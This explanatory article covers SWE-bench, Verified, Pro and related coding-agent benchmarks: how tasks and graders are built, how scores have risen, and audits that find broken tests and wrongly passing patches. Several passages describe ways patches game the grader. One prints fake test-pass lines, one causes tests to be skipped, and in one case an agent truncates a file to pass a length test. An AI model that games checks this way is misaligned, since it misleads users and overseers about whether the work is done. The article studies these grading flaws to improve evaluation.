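# Benchmarks built from issues and tests: what they measure about coding agents and what they cannot measure

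## How the benchmarks are built from issues, pull requests and tests

SWE-bench is a fixed set of programming tasks for testing AI systems that write software. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published it in 2023, and a family of later benchmarks follows its design. Each task comes from the history of a real software project. The system receives the project's code and a written description of a problem, changes the code, and earns credit if a set of automated tests then passes. AI companies quote the scores when they release new models. OpenAI has also used them as evidence on the safety question of how far its models can act without human help.

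### One bug, from report to repair

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a store of files that also records every past change. The repository for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, includes a function named `kernS` that turns a line of text into a mathematical expression. A user found that the function crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Python's error message showed that the function had tried to read a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The user reported this in the project's public tracker and included the few lines of code that caused the crash. Programmers call such a report an issue. They also use the word for a request for a new feature.

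A developer who takes on the issue edits the code, and the resulting set of line changes is called a patch. The developer submits the patch as a pull request, a proposal that other people can read, criticise and ask the developer to revise. The project's maintainers decide whether to accept the pull request, and if they do, they merge it into the main code.

The repair of `kernS` came with an automated test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. This one calls `kernS` on the user's text and checks that the answer equals `2*x/(x-1)`. It fails on the old code, where the function crashes, and passes on the repaired code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the bug as an example of a good task, because the report is clear and the test checks exactly the example the user gave. Projects collect such tests over the years, and developers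 rerun them after a change to see whether it broke anything that used to work.

A coding agent is an AI system that does the developer's part of this process. It uses a language model, which by itself can only produce text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, gives the model tools for reading files, running commands and editing code, and returns the results to it. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, describes two ways of building an agent. In some systems, the designer sets the order of steps: the model locates the faulty code, writes a patch, then checks it. In others, the model chooses each step and changes its approach when a command fails or a test gives an unexpected result. Many systems combine the two. An agent that chooses its own steps might resolve the `kernS` issue by running the user's example, following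 the error message to the line that reads the empty variable, and editing the function until the example works.

### From 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

*SWE-bench* turns finished repairs like this one back into open problems. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) first scraped about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the website where much open-source development takes place. They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests.

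They then kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files. A merge means that the project accepted the change as a solution. The issue provides the text for the agent to read. A change to the test files suggests that the contributor wrote a test for the problem, which can later be used to grade an agent's solution.

To check whether the tests detect the problem, the researchers took each repository as it stood just before the change, added the tests from the pull request and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the pull request and ran the same tests again. A test that fails in the first run and passes in the second, as the `kernS` test does, is a fail-to-pass test. The researchers discarded every candidate that had no such test or that would not install or run properly. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every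 forty of the original pull requests.

The benchmark splits each task's original pull request into two parts. The changes to the program become the gold patch, or reference solution, and the changes to the test files go to the grader, the program that judges the agent's work. The agent receives the issue text and the old snapshot of the repository, but neither part of the pull request. A task counts as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes with the agent's patch applied. Pass-to-pass tests are those that already passed before the repair, and they check that existing behaviour still works. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

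The size of a typical task explains why it looked so hard in 2023. On average, an issue has 195 words, the codebase has about 438,000 lines in 3,000 files, not counting tests, and the gold patch edits about 33 lines, usually in one or two files. Much of the work is therefore finding the code to change. Two or more fail-to-pass tests are used in 40% of the tasks, and in the median task another 51 tests check that existing functions still work. Because a full run was expensive and the first scores were very low, Jimenez and colleagues created SWE-bench Lite, a sample of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and mostly plain bug fixes.

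The procedure needs very little human labour. Anyone can use it to collect new tasks from another Python project, or from issues more recent than a model's training data. But no step requires a person to check whether someone new to the project could work from the issue, or whether the tests would accept a good solution that differs from the original.

### Verified and Pro

OpenAI encountered this weakness when it used SWE-bench for its own risk assessments and found tasks that seemed hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. Together with the benchmark's creators, the company had 93 developers with Python experience examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or higher on either question removed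 the task.

By this standard, 68.3% of the tasks failed, which OpenAI itself thought was probably too harsh. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might be unfair, with many tasks in both groups. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500, which it published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of these tasks and more than an hour for only 45. The same release moved grading into containers, sealed software environments that are identical on every machine, because faults in the set-up had sometimes made tests fail regardless of what the agent did.

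SWE-bench Pro goes after longer work. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, point out that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Their own set, which the data company Scale AI produced, leaves out edits of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. It also moves beyond Python to JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories in three groups:

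| Part of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results open |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks against the public part |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Code private, results published |

Pro's projects were chosen to guard against contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to the tasks it is later tested on. All the open-source projects carry copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a derived work to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. The licences are only a legal deterrent, since the public repositories are as easy to download as any others, and the purchased codebases offer firmer protection.

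Pro also gets its task descriptions differently from the original. The team looked for pairs of consecutive versions of a codebase that differ by a bug fix or a new feature, whether or not a tidy issue existed. People then wrote an issue-style problem statement from the commit messages, pull requests and discussions they could find. They added a list of requirements based on the tests, along with the names of any new functions or classes that the tests call. Other reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. Pro's tasks are larger than Verified's and come with much fuller instructions.

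Among other variants, Multi-SWE-bench has 1,632 tasks in other languages, such as Java, Rust and C++, and SWE-bench Multimodal includes images in issues about user interface faults. All these benchmarks keep the 2023 design. Each task asks for a change that a developer has already made. The agent starts with a written description of what is wrong or missing and a copy of the code from before that change, and tests that it cannot see determine whether it succeeds.

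### Scores since 2023

In the first results, from 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked out files that resembled the issue text, and the model had to write a patch from them in one go, rather than working as an agent in the present sense. With room for about 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, the search missed all the relevant files in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human developer had edited, it still resolved only 4.8%, so poor search explains only part of the failure.

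Scaffolds brought the next gains, and by August 2024 the best entries scored 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite. OpenAI noted at the time that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on Lite, depending on the scaffold. The choice of tasks also affected scores. With the best scaffold tested, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Easier tasks could explain part of that difference, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

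Verified soon became the standard. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on Verified's public leaderboard by 18 September 2025, 74 of them from industry, with a best score of 76.8%. Lite had received no new entries since June. Progress on Verified then seemed to slow. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI attributed many of the remaining failures to faulty tests, found signs that models had seen the tasks in training, and stopped reporting Verified scores.

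The plateau did not last. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) compiled figures from the laboratories' own documents that put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on Verified and its Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. Laboratories choose their own scaffolds and settings for such runs, so a comparison under common conditions is useful. In November 2026, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) ran 18 models through a single scaffold, GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Resolve rates ranged from 64.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The study did not include Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 reached 85.0%, which is 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, below Anthropic's figure. This gap between two runs of one model is as large as many of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

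Scores rose faster on Pro than on Verified, over months rather than years. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks in eight months. The starting point depends on the run, however, and the rise looks much less steep from the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks, with the full requirements in the prompt and a limit of 50 steps. Their best result on the commercial codebases was 17.8%, from Claude Opus 4.1. R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 80.3% on Pro, Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, so in mid-2026 there were still clear gaps on Pro between models whose Verified scores had begun to bunch near the top.

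The laboratories have been changing which benchmarks they report. OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Anthropic still included Verified in its system card for Mythos 5. A system card accompanies a new model and sets out its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers Pro, the multilingual and multimodal versions, and DeepSWE, but has no section on Verified. DeepSWE is a newer set of 113 longer tasks in five languages, and most of the tasks require whole features. Its scores leave more room for improvement. In the November comparison by Goel and colleagues, 17 models resolved between 21.2% and 68.1% of the tasks.

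## What it means for a task to be resolved

A short formula captures the rule for whether a patch resolves its task. Let R be the repository as it stood before the fix, X the agent's patch, and R∘X the code that results when the grader applies X to R. This notation follows Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. Each task has a set F of fail-to-pass tests and a set P of pass-to-pass tests. Then:

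- resolved(X) = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes on R∘X
- resolved(X) = 0 otherwise

The resolve rate is the mean of these values over all the tasks in the benchmark.

The agent can run the old tests, which are part of R, but it cannot see the developer's new tests or the list of tests that count. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes further precautions it takes when running the benchmark. It runs the benchmark without network access, deletes the project history after the issue because that history contains the developer's fix, and instructs the agent not to modify the tests. The grader uses the project's own versions of the test files even if the agent changes its copies, so an agent that renamed a function and updated the tests to match would fail.

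To grade a patch, the grader starts from a clean copy of R, adds the developer's tests and the agent's patch, and runs the test files that the original pull request changed. The pass-to-pass tests come from those same files, which are often a small part of the project's full test suite. If the patch does not fit the code, the grader tries once to repair its formatting, and if the patch still does not fit, it scores 0. A listed test that is missing from the results counts as failed.

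The grader reads test results from a text log, so a patch could cheat by printing lines that look like passed tests. The current grading code, published in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, therefore compares the log with the exit status, a number the test program returns when it finishes. If the exit status signals a failure but the log contains none, the run is invalid. The code also counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch that caused every such test to be skipped would count as resolved.

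### A login bug in Django

The task django\_\_django-11451 comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A Django site can offer several ways to log in, and the framework tries each in turn. The standard method looks up a username in the database and checks the password. Its `authenticate()` function searched the database for a user without a name when a visitor was logging in by another method and had supplied no username or password. It then ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow calculation that protects stored passwords.

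Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported the waste and proposed a remedy in the same text. The gold patch adds exactly the two lines that he suggested:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Their position matters because some sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the function has a step that looks for this identifier. The gold patch puts the new check after that step.

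Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of the test file from a later release of Django, includes a test for the new behaviour. It tries to log in with no credentials, with only a username, and with only a password, and checks each time that the site made no database queries and never ran the hasher. The old code fails this test. Other tests in the file cover behaviour that the fix should not change. One checks that the hasher runs exactly once whether or not a username exists, so that an attacker cannot discover valid usernames by timing the site's replies. Another logs in with an email address.

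### Grading four patches

Suppose four agents submit patches for this issue, and the task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests. The patches and test counts are invented.

The first agent writes the same fix as the developer. The second writes the same two lines but puts them at the top of the function, before the step that looks for an email address. Anyone who logs in by email now appears to have no username, so the login fails, and so does the old test for email logins. The third agent splits the function into two branches, one for usernames and one for other identifiers, and copies all the login code into each, which is clumsy but works correctly. The fourth agent submits an empty patch.

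| Patch | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 2 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 1 |
| Fix that breaks email logins | 2 of 2 | 39 of 40 | 0 |
| Clumsy fix with duplicated code | 2 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 1 |
| Empty patch | 0 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 0 |

A clean fix and a clumsy one that duplicates the login code receive the same score, because the tests check what the code does and both versions do the same thing. With the clumsy fix, however, developers would have to keep the two copies in sync from then on.

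An empty patch scores zero on every task because it leaves R unchanged, and the benchmark includes only tasks with at least one test that fails on R. This format therefore excludes tasks where the right response is to change nothing, such as a report of a bug that someone has already fixed, so Gloaguen and colleagues had to build a separate benchmark to study them.

### Choices built into the score

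Because there is no partial credit, the second patch scored the same as no patch at all, even though it did everything the issue asked for. Jimenez and colleagues called this outcome "Breaking Resolved" and named four other kinds of failure, but none of the five counts towards the resolve rate. The current code also has a "partial" status for patches that pass some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests, but the second patch would not qualify because it fails some of the pass-to-pass tests.

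The all-or-nothing rule is harsh, but scoring by the share of tests passed would work badly. The second patch would get 98% and the empty patch 95%, because most of the tests already pass without a patch. Counting only fail-to-pass tests would avoid this, but it would give full marks to a patch that locks out everyone who logs in by email. In 2023 the choice made little practical difference, since most of the unresolved patches that could be applied passed no fail-to-pass tests.

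Every task also has equal weight. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the gold patches for tasks that reviewers estimated would take under fifteen minutes change five lines on average. Only three tasks in Verified have an estimate of more than four hours, and each adds as much to the score as a five-line fix. An agent that resolved every task estimated at up to an hour and none of the longer ones would score 91%.

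Each agent submits one patch per task, with no feedback and no chance to revise it. In an open-source project, a maintainer who noticed the broken email login would probably have asked for a correction, and the contributor would have moved two lines. A scaffold may still check its work before submitting. Some scaffolds produce several candidate patches and pick one, which costs more and tends to score higher. The Verified leaderboard on the SWE-bench website lists such systems alongside simple agents that make one attempt. Brand and Denain recommend looking at single-attempt scores, which are closer to what a user of a coding tool experiences.

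This is one reason a resolve rate describes a model and its scaffold together. Brand and Denain found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. The gap may be partly due to some models often failing to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. A custom scaffold made a smaller difference for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, raising its score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

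Developing a scaffold further does not reliably raise its score. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, on 50 Verified tasks. The resolve rate did not improve statistically significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. With only 50 tasks, each one is worth two percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

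### How precise a score is

A resolve rate is an average over a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different result. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a resolve rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.5 points, so the score is compatible with a true rate from 76.5% to 83.5%. Scores on smaller benchmarks are less precise. Gloaguen and colleagues report a margin of 6.2 points either way for a score of 72% on 200 tasks, which agrees with the formula. On the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, the top score in Goel and colleagues' comparison is 68.1%, with a margin of about 8.6 points.

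The formula treats the tasks as independent, but tasks from the same project are similar. An agent that does well on one is likely to do well on others, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Comparisons between two agents can be more precise than these margins suggest, because both agents attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both resolve or both fail do not affect the difference between them. Suppose one agent resolves 25 tasks that the other fails, and fails 10 that the other resolves. It leads by 15 tasks, or 3 points on a benchmark of 500. The margin on that lead is about 2.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of tasks, even though the two agents' separate intervals may overlap. Gloaguen and colleagues use a test of this kind, McNemar's test, to compare different instructions to the same agent.

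Neither calculation accounts for differences between runs. The two scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on Verified, 88.6% and 85.0%, come from the same set of tasks, so the gap must come from the scaffold, the settings or chance variation in the model's output.

### The case for grading by tests

Grading patches by running tests lets an agent solve the problem in its own way. Jimenez and colleagues counted this among the benchmark's strengths, since a model may find a solution the original developer did not think of. A patch for the Django issue could put the check in a separate function, or reverse the condition and put the rest of the code inside it, and either version would pass the tests.

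Once a task exists, the method also doesn't require anyone to read the patch and judge whether it is good enough, and two laboratories that grade the same patch should reach the same verdict. A language model could judge patches instead of a person, but it would make errors of its own. When Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what agents had done during their runs, about a fifth of its labels were wrong when checked against human labels, and it missed a quarter of the labels that people had assigned. Labelling behaviour differs from judging patches, but these error rates give some idea of the noise that a model judge can add.

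Grading is also fast. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, one 16-core machine can grade all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite in about 15 to 30 minutes, or three to six seconds per task. The faster time requires about 2,000 gigabytes of storage for the prepared environments. Researchers can therefore grade thousands of patches without hiring anyone, though these figures don't include running the agent.

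Results are mostly repeatable. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs network access. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks to evaluate GPT-5. These omissions could change a score by a few points at most, and Epoch AI expects the effect of its own omissions to be far smaller.

The main alternative to running code or using a judge is to score how closely the text of the agent's patch matches the gold patch. This would work even for issues that have no tests, but it would score the Django patches wrongly. The patch that breaks email logins adds the same two lines as the gold patch, only higher up in the function, so it would score close to the maximum. The clumsy patch would score far lower, even though it works.

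GPT-5.2 made this mistake when OpenAI, investigating what models remember of the benchmark, asked it to recall the fix for this task. The model produced the right two lines but put them at the top of the function, where they would break email logins. Its answer would have scored well on similarity to the original fix but failed the email test.

Scoring patches by their similarity to the gold patch would have penalized the duplicated code, which passed the tests, but only because the original developer happened to write something shorter. An agent that improved on the developer's design would lose marks in the same way. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests alone could not guarantee reliable results, since model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. Tests can also reject some correct patches and accept some faulty ones.

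## Correct patches that fail and wrong patches that pass

A grader makes a false rejection when it fails a correct patch and a false acceptance when it passes a wrong one. Both errors arise because a developer who writes tests for a pull request already has one particular solution and wants to check that it works. OpenAI points out that such tests validate a specific change rather than set a standard for every possible solution. The developer knows the names of the new functions, so a test can call them directly. The developer also knows how the new code treats unusual inputs, and may see no need to test them.

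Flaws in the tests do limited harm in the project itself, where maintainers also read the change. A benchmark runs the same tests on code that the test writer never saw. A correct patch can fail if a test depends on a detail that the issue leaves open, and a wrong patch can pass if no test covers something that the issue requires.

### Correct patches that fail

For its February 2026 audit of Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its 2025 model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

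In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests are too strict and require an implementation detail that the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description does not ask for. A further 5.1% have other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a codebase. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's solution included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports this function before any test runs. An agent could make pyreverse read the hints correctly and draw the right diagram, but put the code in a function with a different name. Python would then stop at the import, and every test in the file would count as failed.

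In sympy-18199, the description covers only part of what the tests check. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a solution of x⁵ ≡ 17² (mod 17) because 17² is a multiple of 17, but the function does not return it. The developer's pull request resolved this issue and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the agent the text of only this one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

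Three developers had approved each of these tasks in 2024, so such faults are evidently hard to spot. OpenAI found many of the same problems when it audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, despite their fuller descriptions. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review.

OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each repository, ran tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The agents' count may be lower partly because they could often settle an apparent ambiguity by reading nearby code. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both could have missed some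 faults. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts and led it to withdraw its recommendation of Pro.

Most of the fault types in the Pro audit cause correct patches to fail. These are overly strict tests, missing requirements, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The reviewers also found tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches can pass.

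### Wrong patches that pass

The 2024 review that produced Verified did not screen for tests that are too lenient. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for these by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran the new tests on patches that had already passed. When a patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

One example comes from Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the task was to make it handle missing data. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the developer's test because x and y are always missing from the same rows there, so the columns end up the same length. It fails an added test in which only an x value is missing.

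Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them failed the tests that the researchers added. Another 79 wrong patches had passed on Verified because of a bug in the benchmark's code for reading test logs, not because of gaps in the tests, and they no longer passed once the bug was fixed. The code sometimes read a line of description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test, which corrupted the lists of required tests in 271 tasks.

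The two groups overlap slightly and together contain 169 wrong patches on Verified. Nearly half of the errors on Verified were therefore bookkeeping errors that more thorough tests would not have prevented. The same checks found 176 wrong patches on SWE-bench Lite, for a total of 345 across the two leaderboards.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three agents on Verified. They first ran each project's full test suite instead of only the test files that the benchmark uses, which exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). One of these changed how Django encodes a visitor's session data and failed an existing test of the matching decoding function. The benchmark does not run the file that contains this test.

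Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that the developers' tests miss. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch, and asks for tests that one patch passes and the other fails. The tool found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not necessarily a fault, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

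One of the wrong patches was for SymPy's `Point2D`, which creates a point in the plane. `Point2D` should reject imaginary coordinates, but it also rejected real ones when an option called `evaluate` was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so the user's example worked, but `Point2D` then accepted imaginary coordinates too. Half of the 22 wrong patches, including this one, fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Another six fixed only some of the cases that the issue covers.

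The undecided patches show how much an issue can leave unspecified. One of them fixes an error that stopped users from saving certain figures in Matplotlib, a plotting library, but a figure reloaded with this patch no longer has its canvas, the object it is drawn on. With the gold patch, the canvas remains available after reloading. The issue does not state which outcome the user needs.

Wang and colleagues used their results to estimate how many of all 877 passing patches were wrong. At a rate of 22 in 77, about 74 of the 260 differing patches would be wrong. Another 23 had failed the developers' full set of tests but did not show up in the PatchDiff comparison. The total of 97 is about 11% of the passing patches, enough to inflate the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. If all the undecided cases were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

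Later estimates were both higher and lower. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated tests for code that the developers' tests did not reach. They also had a model write deliberately faulty patches that passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents on Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

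Some of these rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the agent must pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skip this step and fail a new test that uses a numeric password. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the test may enforce a precaution that only the original developer thought of. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, note that 53 of the 500 tasks at first had added tests tied to the gold patch. The SWE-ABS team revised or removed those tests before calculating the results.

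*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by starting from the task description. Its auditing agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, splits the description into separate requirements and looks for places where a passing patch might violate one. It then writes a test for each suspected fault. A test counts only if the gold patch passes it, which confirms that the expected result is right, and the agent's patch fails it. A second agent discards any test that checks for something the description doesn't require.

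The main estimates of wrong patches among those that passed are:

| Study | Benchmark | Passing patches | Method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Verified | 877 | All the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Verified | 877 | Adds comparison with the gold patch and inspection | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | Verified | 11,041 | SWE-ABS tests | 19.8% |
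| Yao and colleagues | Verified | 805 | Separate audit of each patch | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | Pro, public part | 751 | Separate audit of each patch | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | 2,848 | Separate audit of each patch | 43.5% |

The two 2026 studies disagree about Verified partly because they examined different agents' patches and used tests that differ in strictness. When Yao and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS method to three other benchmarks and audited the patches it rejected, they confirmed only about half of the rejections. If the same proportion held on Verified, the 19.8% would fall to about 10%, close to Wang and colleagues' estimate. A rate of 8% to 11% therefore fits most of the evidence for Verified, although every method may miss some faults.

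The rates for Pro and DeepSWE are several times higher. Their tasks are longer, which leaves more requirements for a test writer to overlook. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tests by hand for the benchmark rather than taking them from old pull requests. One test compares the lengths of two compressed files. An agent passed it by cutting the end off a valid file, which made the file short enough but unusable. Yao and colleagues report an overall rate of 34.4% across five benchmarks, but almost two-thirds of the patches behind that figure come from DeepSWE.

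### Why the estimates of flawed tasks differ

The February audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of Verified without counting any flaws in the 362 tasks it didn't cover. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. They found about 80 tasks that none of the leaderboard's top five entries had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same share of all 80 or so is invalid, the error rate for the whole benchmark is about 6%. Including tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%, and a looser standard would lower it to about 5%.

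The gap comes from the reviewers' verdicts, not from the number of tasks under suspicion. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were invalid, that would be 48 tasks, or 9.7% of Verified, which is within the earlier range. Brand and Denain thought their standard was strict. For example, they rejected one task because the issue mentions negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes. Yet OpenAI's reviewers found faults in a much larger share of the tasks they examined. With six or more people reading each task, they had more chances to notice a problem.

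Neither group examined a random sample of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues caution that OpenAI sampled tasks that a model often failed, so the sample shows what kinds of fault exist but not how common they are across all 500 tasks. The 16.4% is a minimum only if we accept the reviewers' standard.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, examined rejected patches instead of tasks. It checked 31 of them, covering 27 issues, and found that the grader had rejected valid work for one issue (3.7%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 0.1% to 19%. METR also did not choose the patches at random.

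Even with better data, METR's figure could be well below the share of flawed tasks, because a flawed test causes a false rejection only when an agent submits a correct patch. In pylint-4551, for example, if an agent misreads the type hints, its patch should fail regardless of what it names its function.

Agents can also pass broken tasks, which is how a model could score 80.3% on Pro even though about 30% of the tasks are broken. That score means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review classed as broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers classed as broken.

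Some broken tasks are easier than they should be. The agent-assisted review identified overly lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of Pro's tasks (about 30), and the engineers did so in 9.4% (about 69). Excluding these leaves 170 or 180 broken tasks, depending on the review, which is more than the 144 tasks the model failed. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with overly strict tests or faulty descriptions. It may have guessed a function name from the project's naming conventions or inferred a missing requirement from the surrounding code, and in some cases it may have remembered the original fix.

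The 80.3% probably also includes wrong patches for tasks that nobody flagged. If 29.2% of the passes were wrong, as Yao and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, only about 57% of the tasks would have a correct solution.

Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified, so it failed only 22 or 23 tasks. OpenAI's reviewers had found serious faults in 82 tasks, and OpenAI described these faults as making a task extremely difficult or impossible. The model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Either many of them were easier than the reviewers believed, or the model had details that their issues do not provide.

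### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. If 7.8% of the passing patches are wrong, about 31 of them should not count. That leaves 369 correct solutions, or 73.8%. But this corrects only for false acceptances, and some of the 100 rejected patches may be right. With p for the reported score, a for the share of passes that are wrong and b for the share of failures that are correct, the corrected score is:

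p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

For this agent, the corrected score is 73.8% plus 0.2 × b. If METR's 3.7% applied to the agent's failures, that would be 74.5%. The two errors would cancel out if 31 of the 100 rejected patches were correct. Brand and Denain found that 35% of the hardest tasks were invalid. If the same share of the agent's failures were on invalid tasks, the errors could cancel out, but only if the agent had submitted correct patches for nearly all of them. On this evidence, a score of 80% is more likely to be too high than too low, though the studies do not measure b well enough to show by how much.

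At higher scores, fewer rejected patches remain that could be correct and offset the wrong passes. If 7.8% of passes are wrong, any score above 92.8% is too high even if every rejected patch is correct. A score of 95.5% could be accurate only if fewer than 4.8% of the passes were wrong. The 7.8% comes from agents of late 2024, and newer models may have a lower rate, although Yao and colleagues, using a different method, found 7.6% for the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

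Errors also affect the ranking of agents because they do not change every score equally. In December 2024, the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified in the UTBoost study scored 55.0% and 54.2%. The study found that seven of the leader's passing patches and three of the runner-up's were wrong, and correcting for these left both at 53.6%.

### What better tests could fix

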